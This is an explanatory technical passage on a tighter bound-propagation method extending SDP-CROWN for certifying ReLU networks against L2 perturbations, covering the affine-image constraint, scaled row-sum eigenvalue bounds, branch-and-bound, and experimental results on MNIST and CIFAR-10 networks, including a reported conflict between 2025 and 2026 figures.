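The functional loss arises because SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from the triangles, which suit the box. The single neuron from the last section shows this. Its score is −ReLU(z), with z between −0.5 and 1.5, so the true minimum is −1.5. With the triangle's slope of −0.75, SDP-CROWN's best offset is −0.4375, which gives a bound of −1.5625. A slope of −2/3 lowers the offset to −0.5 but raises the bound to −1.5, which is exact.

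### The exact image as a constraint

The new method makes the slopes g free variables and adds the constraint that z = Wx + b for some x in an axis-aligned ellipsoid around the layer's inputs. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-widths. For the original L2 ball, D is ρ times the identity. The method also keeps the preactivation limits and the old axis-aligned enclosure of z as constraints.

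At the first layer, this describes the set of preactivations exactly. At later layers, the ellipsoid around x is already an approximation, so earlier errors carry over, but multiplying by W adds no new ones.

SDP-CROWN has one multiplier λ per layer because a ball limits only the plain sum of the squared deviations from the centre ẑ. The affine image also limits weighted sums, so each neuron j can have its own multiplier λⱼ > 0. Suppose that Σ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² never exceeds some number σ on the image. Then

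c·ReLU(z) − g·z ≥ Σ [cⱼReLU(zⱼ) − gⱼzⱼ + (λⱼ/2)(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)²] − σ/2.

The neurons no longer share a constraint, so we can minimize each term separately. This gives the offset

h = −½ [σ + Σ (mⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)],  with mⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0).

If all the λⱼ are equal and σ = λr², this is SDP-CROWN's formula. The full theorem also has a multiplier for each neuron's preactivation limits and one for the axis-aligned enclosure.

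The same two-by-two matrix shows the benefit. Suppose the inputs range over the unit disc, the biases are zero, and the score difference is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Its true minimum is −2, at the input (1, 0). All the methods in the table use slopes of −½, so the linear part of the bound is never below −1.

| Set that encloses the preactivations | Offset | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Box (α-CROWN) | −1.144 | −2.144 |
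| Disc (SDP-CROWN) | −1.144 | −2.144 |
| Axis-aligned ellipse (extended SDP-CROWN) | −1.042 | −2.042 |
| Exact tilted ellipse | −1 | −2 |

The disc does no better than the box here because it is far too wide along the ellipse's short axis. The last row uses λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1/3 and σ = 1.

### The semidefinite condition returns

To find a valid σ, write x = x̂ + Du, where u has length at most 1. The weighted sum of squares becomes uᵀMu, with

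M = DWᵀdiag(λ)WD.

So σ is valid exactly when σI − M is positive semidefinite, that is, when σ is at least the largest eigenvalue of M. M has one row per input to the layer, so it has 784 rows for the first layer of an MNIST network and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. It also changes whenever the multipliers do. Chiu and colleagues judged that enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a large, dense SDP at every step, which bound propagation was meant to avoid.

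SDP-CROWN in effect uses the simpler condition that σ is at least ‖WD‖₂² times the largest λⱼ. This condition does not depend on which neurons have small multipliers or which directions W stretches least. In the example above, it would require σ = 2.62 instead of 1.

### Scaled row sums

The new method bounds the largest eigenvalue by a scaled version of Gershgorin's row-sum test. For any positive numbers l₁, …, lₙ, the largest eigenvalue of M is at most

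maxᵢ [Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|],

where the sum runs over all j other than i. To see why, take an eigenvector v for the largest eigenvalue and choose the row i in which |vᵢ|/lᵢ is largest. In that row, the eigenvalue equals Mᵢᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼvⱼ/vᵢ, and |vⱼ/vᵢ| is at most lⱼ/lᵢ.

The matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) has largest eigenvalue (5 + √13)/2, or about 4.303. When l₁ = l₂, the row sums are 5 and 2, so the plain test gives 5. With t = l₂/l₁, the scaled row sums are 4 + t and 1 + 1/t. Decreasing t lowers the first and raises the second, and both equal about 4.303 at t ≈ 0.303. The best scaling therefore gives the exact eigenvalue, and l₁ and l₂ are proportional to the entries of its eigenvector.

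Scaling cannot always close the gap, because the test ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries. The best value it can give is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with each off-diagonal entry replaced by its absolute value. This equals the true value if flipping the signs of some inputs makes all the off-diagonal entries non-negative, which is always possible with two inputs but not always with three. For example, the 3-by-3 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere has a largest eigenvalue of 3, but every scaling gives at least 4, because both ratios lⱼ/lᵢ are at least 1 in the row with the smallest lᵢ.

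The loss can be larger in wide fully connected layers. For 784 inputs, 100 neurons and random weights of +1 or −1, with every λⱼ = 1 and D the identity, the largest eigenvalue is about 1,440. The row sums are about 6,350, and scaling hardly helps because they are all similar.

The theorem's safeguard against this is a multiplier η ≥ 0 for the axis-aligned enclosure with half-widths dⱼ. It adds η to the objective but replaces λⱼ with λⱼ − η/dⱼ² inside M. Choosing λⱼ = η/dⱼ² makes the matrix zero and leaves SDP-CROWN's offset for that enclosure. With well-chosen multipliers, the new bound is therefore at least as good as the old one, even where the row sums are poor.

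The test gives an upper bound on the eigenvalue for every choice of the lᵢ, so the method can be stopped at any step and the certificate is still sound, apart from rounding errors. Unlike SDP-FO, the method needs no final eigendecomposition.

### Sparse matrices from convolutions

The row sums suit convolutional layers best. Each neuron in such a layer depends on only a small window of the input, so an entry of M can be nonzero only if some window contains the two inputs it corresponds to. With a 4-by-4 window, an input interacts only with inputs in a 7-by-7 patch around it.

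For a one-channel MNIST image, each row of M therefore has at most 49 nonzero entries out of 784. For a three-channel CIFAR-10 image, each row has at most 147 out of 3,072, so the whole matrix has fewer than 500,000 nonzero entries out of 9.4 million. The GPU code processes all the windows in parallel and adds up only these entries. The largest entries tend to lie near the diagonal, which keeps the row sums close to the eigenvalue.

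The method has many more variables than SDP-CROWN. The first layer of the small MNIST network has 10,193 per score difference: 3,136 slopes, 3,136 λⱼ, 3,136 multipliers for the preactivation limits, 784 scaling numbers and η. Each is either unrestricted or limited only in sign, so gradient ascent can optimize them as it does α-CROWN's slopes.

The theory also covers other input sets. For an L-infinity box, the penalty is the sum of all the scaled row sums instead of the largest one. The experiments tested only L2 perturbations.

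### Adding branch-and-bound

Chiu and colleagues also use the new bound in β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search. Each split adds one multiplier, and each subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers, so a few gradient steps are enough.

The search has to keep the work per subproblem small. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain that existing verifiers usually compute the preactivation limits once and keep them fixed during the search, because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the limits can take ten seconds per subproblem. Their shortcut takes 0.3 seconds. It uses the splits to shrink the box of allowed inputs, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box. An L2 ball would need different formulas.

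Affine-image SDP-CROWN similarly saves computation by fixing the λⱼ and the scaling numbers at the values found before the first split, so it computes the row sums only once. The bounds remain valid in every subproblem but may be looser than if the verifier optimized these variables again.

### Five networks without Lipschitz regularization

The main experiment used five convolutional networks from earlier work by Salman and colleagues and by Dathathri and colleagues. Two had ordinary training and three had adversarial training. None had a penalty on its layer norms, and the products of those norms ranged from 325 to 1,132, so certificates based on the product alone covered no images.

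The table gives verified accuracy under L2 perturbations and the average time per image on a server with four RTX 4090 graphics cards. The percentages are consistent with 200 test images per network, the same number as in 2025. BICCOS was the best of the older branching verifiers. All the branching methods had a limit of 150 seconds. SDP-CROWN ran in its extended form, which includes preactivation limits.

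| Network | L2 radius | PGD upper bound | Affine-image, with branching | Affine-image alone | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 86.5%, 27 s | 69%, 10 s | 42%, 8 s | 30.5%, 112 s |
| MNIST, CNN-small, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5%, 7 s | 90.5%, 4 s | 33%, 8 s | 3.5%, 147 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5%, 40 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 34.5%, 7 s | 25%, 104 s |
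| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 49%, 49 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 9%, 8 s | 13.5%, 123 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 42%, 43 s | 37.5%, 21 s | 14.5%, 7 s | 13.5%, 116 s |

On CNN-A-Adv, SDP-CROWN certified fewer images than BICCOS. The new bound alone certified more than four times as many as SDP-CROWN. Adding branching raised the certified share to 49% but left 14.5% of the images undecided, compared with 2% on the adversarially trained MNIST network.

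Branching helps much more when the bound for each subproblem is tight. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, BICCOS nearly always reached its time limit and certified 3.5%, while the new method with branching certified 96.5% in an average of seven seconds.

These results also weaken the case for the special training used in 2025. The adversarially trained MNIST network has the same layers as the regularized ConvSmall, but its verified accuracy of 96.5% at a radius of 0.25 is higher than ConvSmall's clean accuracy of 87.5%.

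Networks designed for certification are still ahead on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt reached 73.2% at a radius slightly larger than 32/255, though it has over a thousand times as many parameters as CNN-A-Adv.

### What each change contributes

An ablation measured the average lower bound on the robustness margin over 20 images and all nine wrong classes, at a range of L2 radii. On the networks without regularization, freeing the slopes gave a tighter bound than the original SDP-CROWN. Adding the affine image with all the lᵢ equal to 1 tightened it further, and optimizing the lᵢ gave the tightest bound. The lead over SDP-CROWN and α-CROWN grew with the radius. Because the test compared average margins and not certified images, it ranks the three changes but does not show how much each contributed to the gain of 30 percentage points on CNN-A-Adv.

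In these experiments, Chiu and colleagues imposed the affine-image constraint only at the first layer. There the input set is exactly a ball, so the constraint loses nothing, and the matrix M is sparsest. In CNN-A-Adv's second layer, which takes 16 channels as input, a row of M can have 784 nonzero entries instead of 147, and in the fully connected layers M is dense. The constraint's benefit in deeper layers remains untested.

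All five networks were also small, with three hidden layers and fewer than 10,000 neurons each, counting inputs and outputs. That is below the size at which Chiu and colleagues consider a full SDP impractical. The results show a large gain in tightness on networks without regularization, but they do not show that the gain holds for deeper or much larger ones. The method supports only ReLU networks so far.

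### The regularized networks, and a conflict over one of them

The new method did run on larger networks in the second part of the experiment, which repeated the 2025 comparison on the nine regularized networks. There it used SDP-CROWN's propagated balls, which were already nearly tight, without adding the affine image. Its improvement of 2 to 11.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN therefore probably came mostly from the free slopes.

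With branching, verified accuracy was within two points of the PGD upper bound on all nine. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 65,546 neurons, at an L2 radius of 8/255, the new method certified 66.5% of the images in 8 seconds each. Branching raised this to 70.5% in 14 seconds each, compared with an upper bound of 72.5%. On the small convolutional MNIST network, at a radius of 0.3, the certified share and the upper bound were both 84.5%, so this is the network's exact robust accuracy on the test images.

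On the fully connected MNIST network at a radius of 1.0, the 2026 attack's upper bound of 50.5% conflicts with the 53% that Chiu and colleagues reported for BM-Full in 2025. Both papers list layers of 784, 100, 100 and 10 neurons and a clean accuracy of 79%, and in 2026 the group took the network directly from the earlier study. α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the product of layer norms also certified the same shares in both years, at 1.5%, 32.5% and 29% respectively. The published conference version of the 2025 paper also gives 53%, so the figure is not a misprint confined to the preprint.

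On this network, the new method certified 44% of the images in 2 seconds each, and 49.5% in 8 seconds each with branching. If the 2026 attack results are correct, no sound verifier can certify more than one percentage point beyond that.
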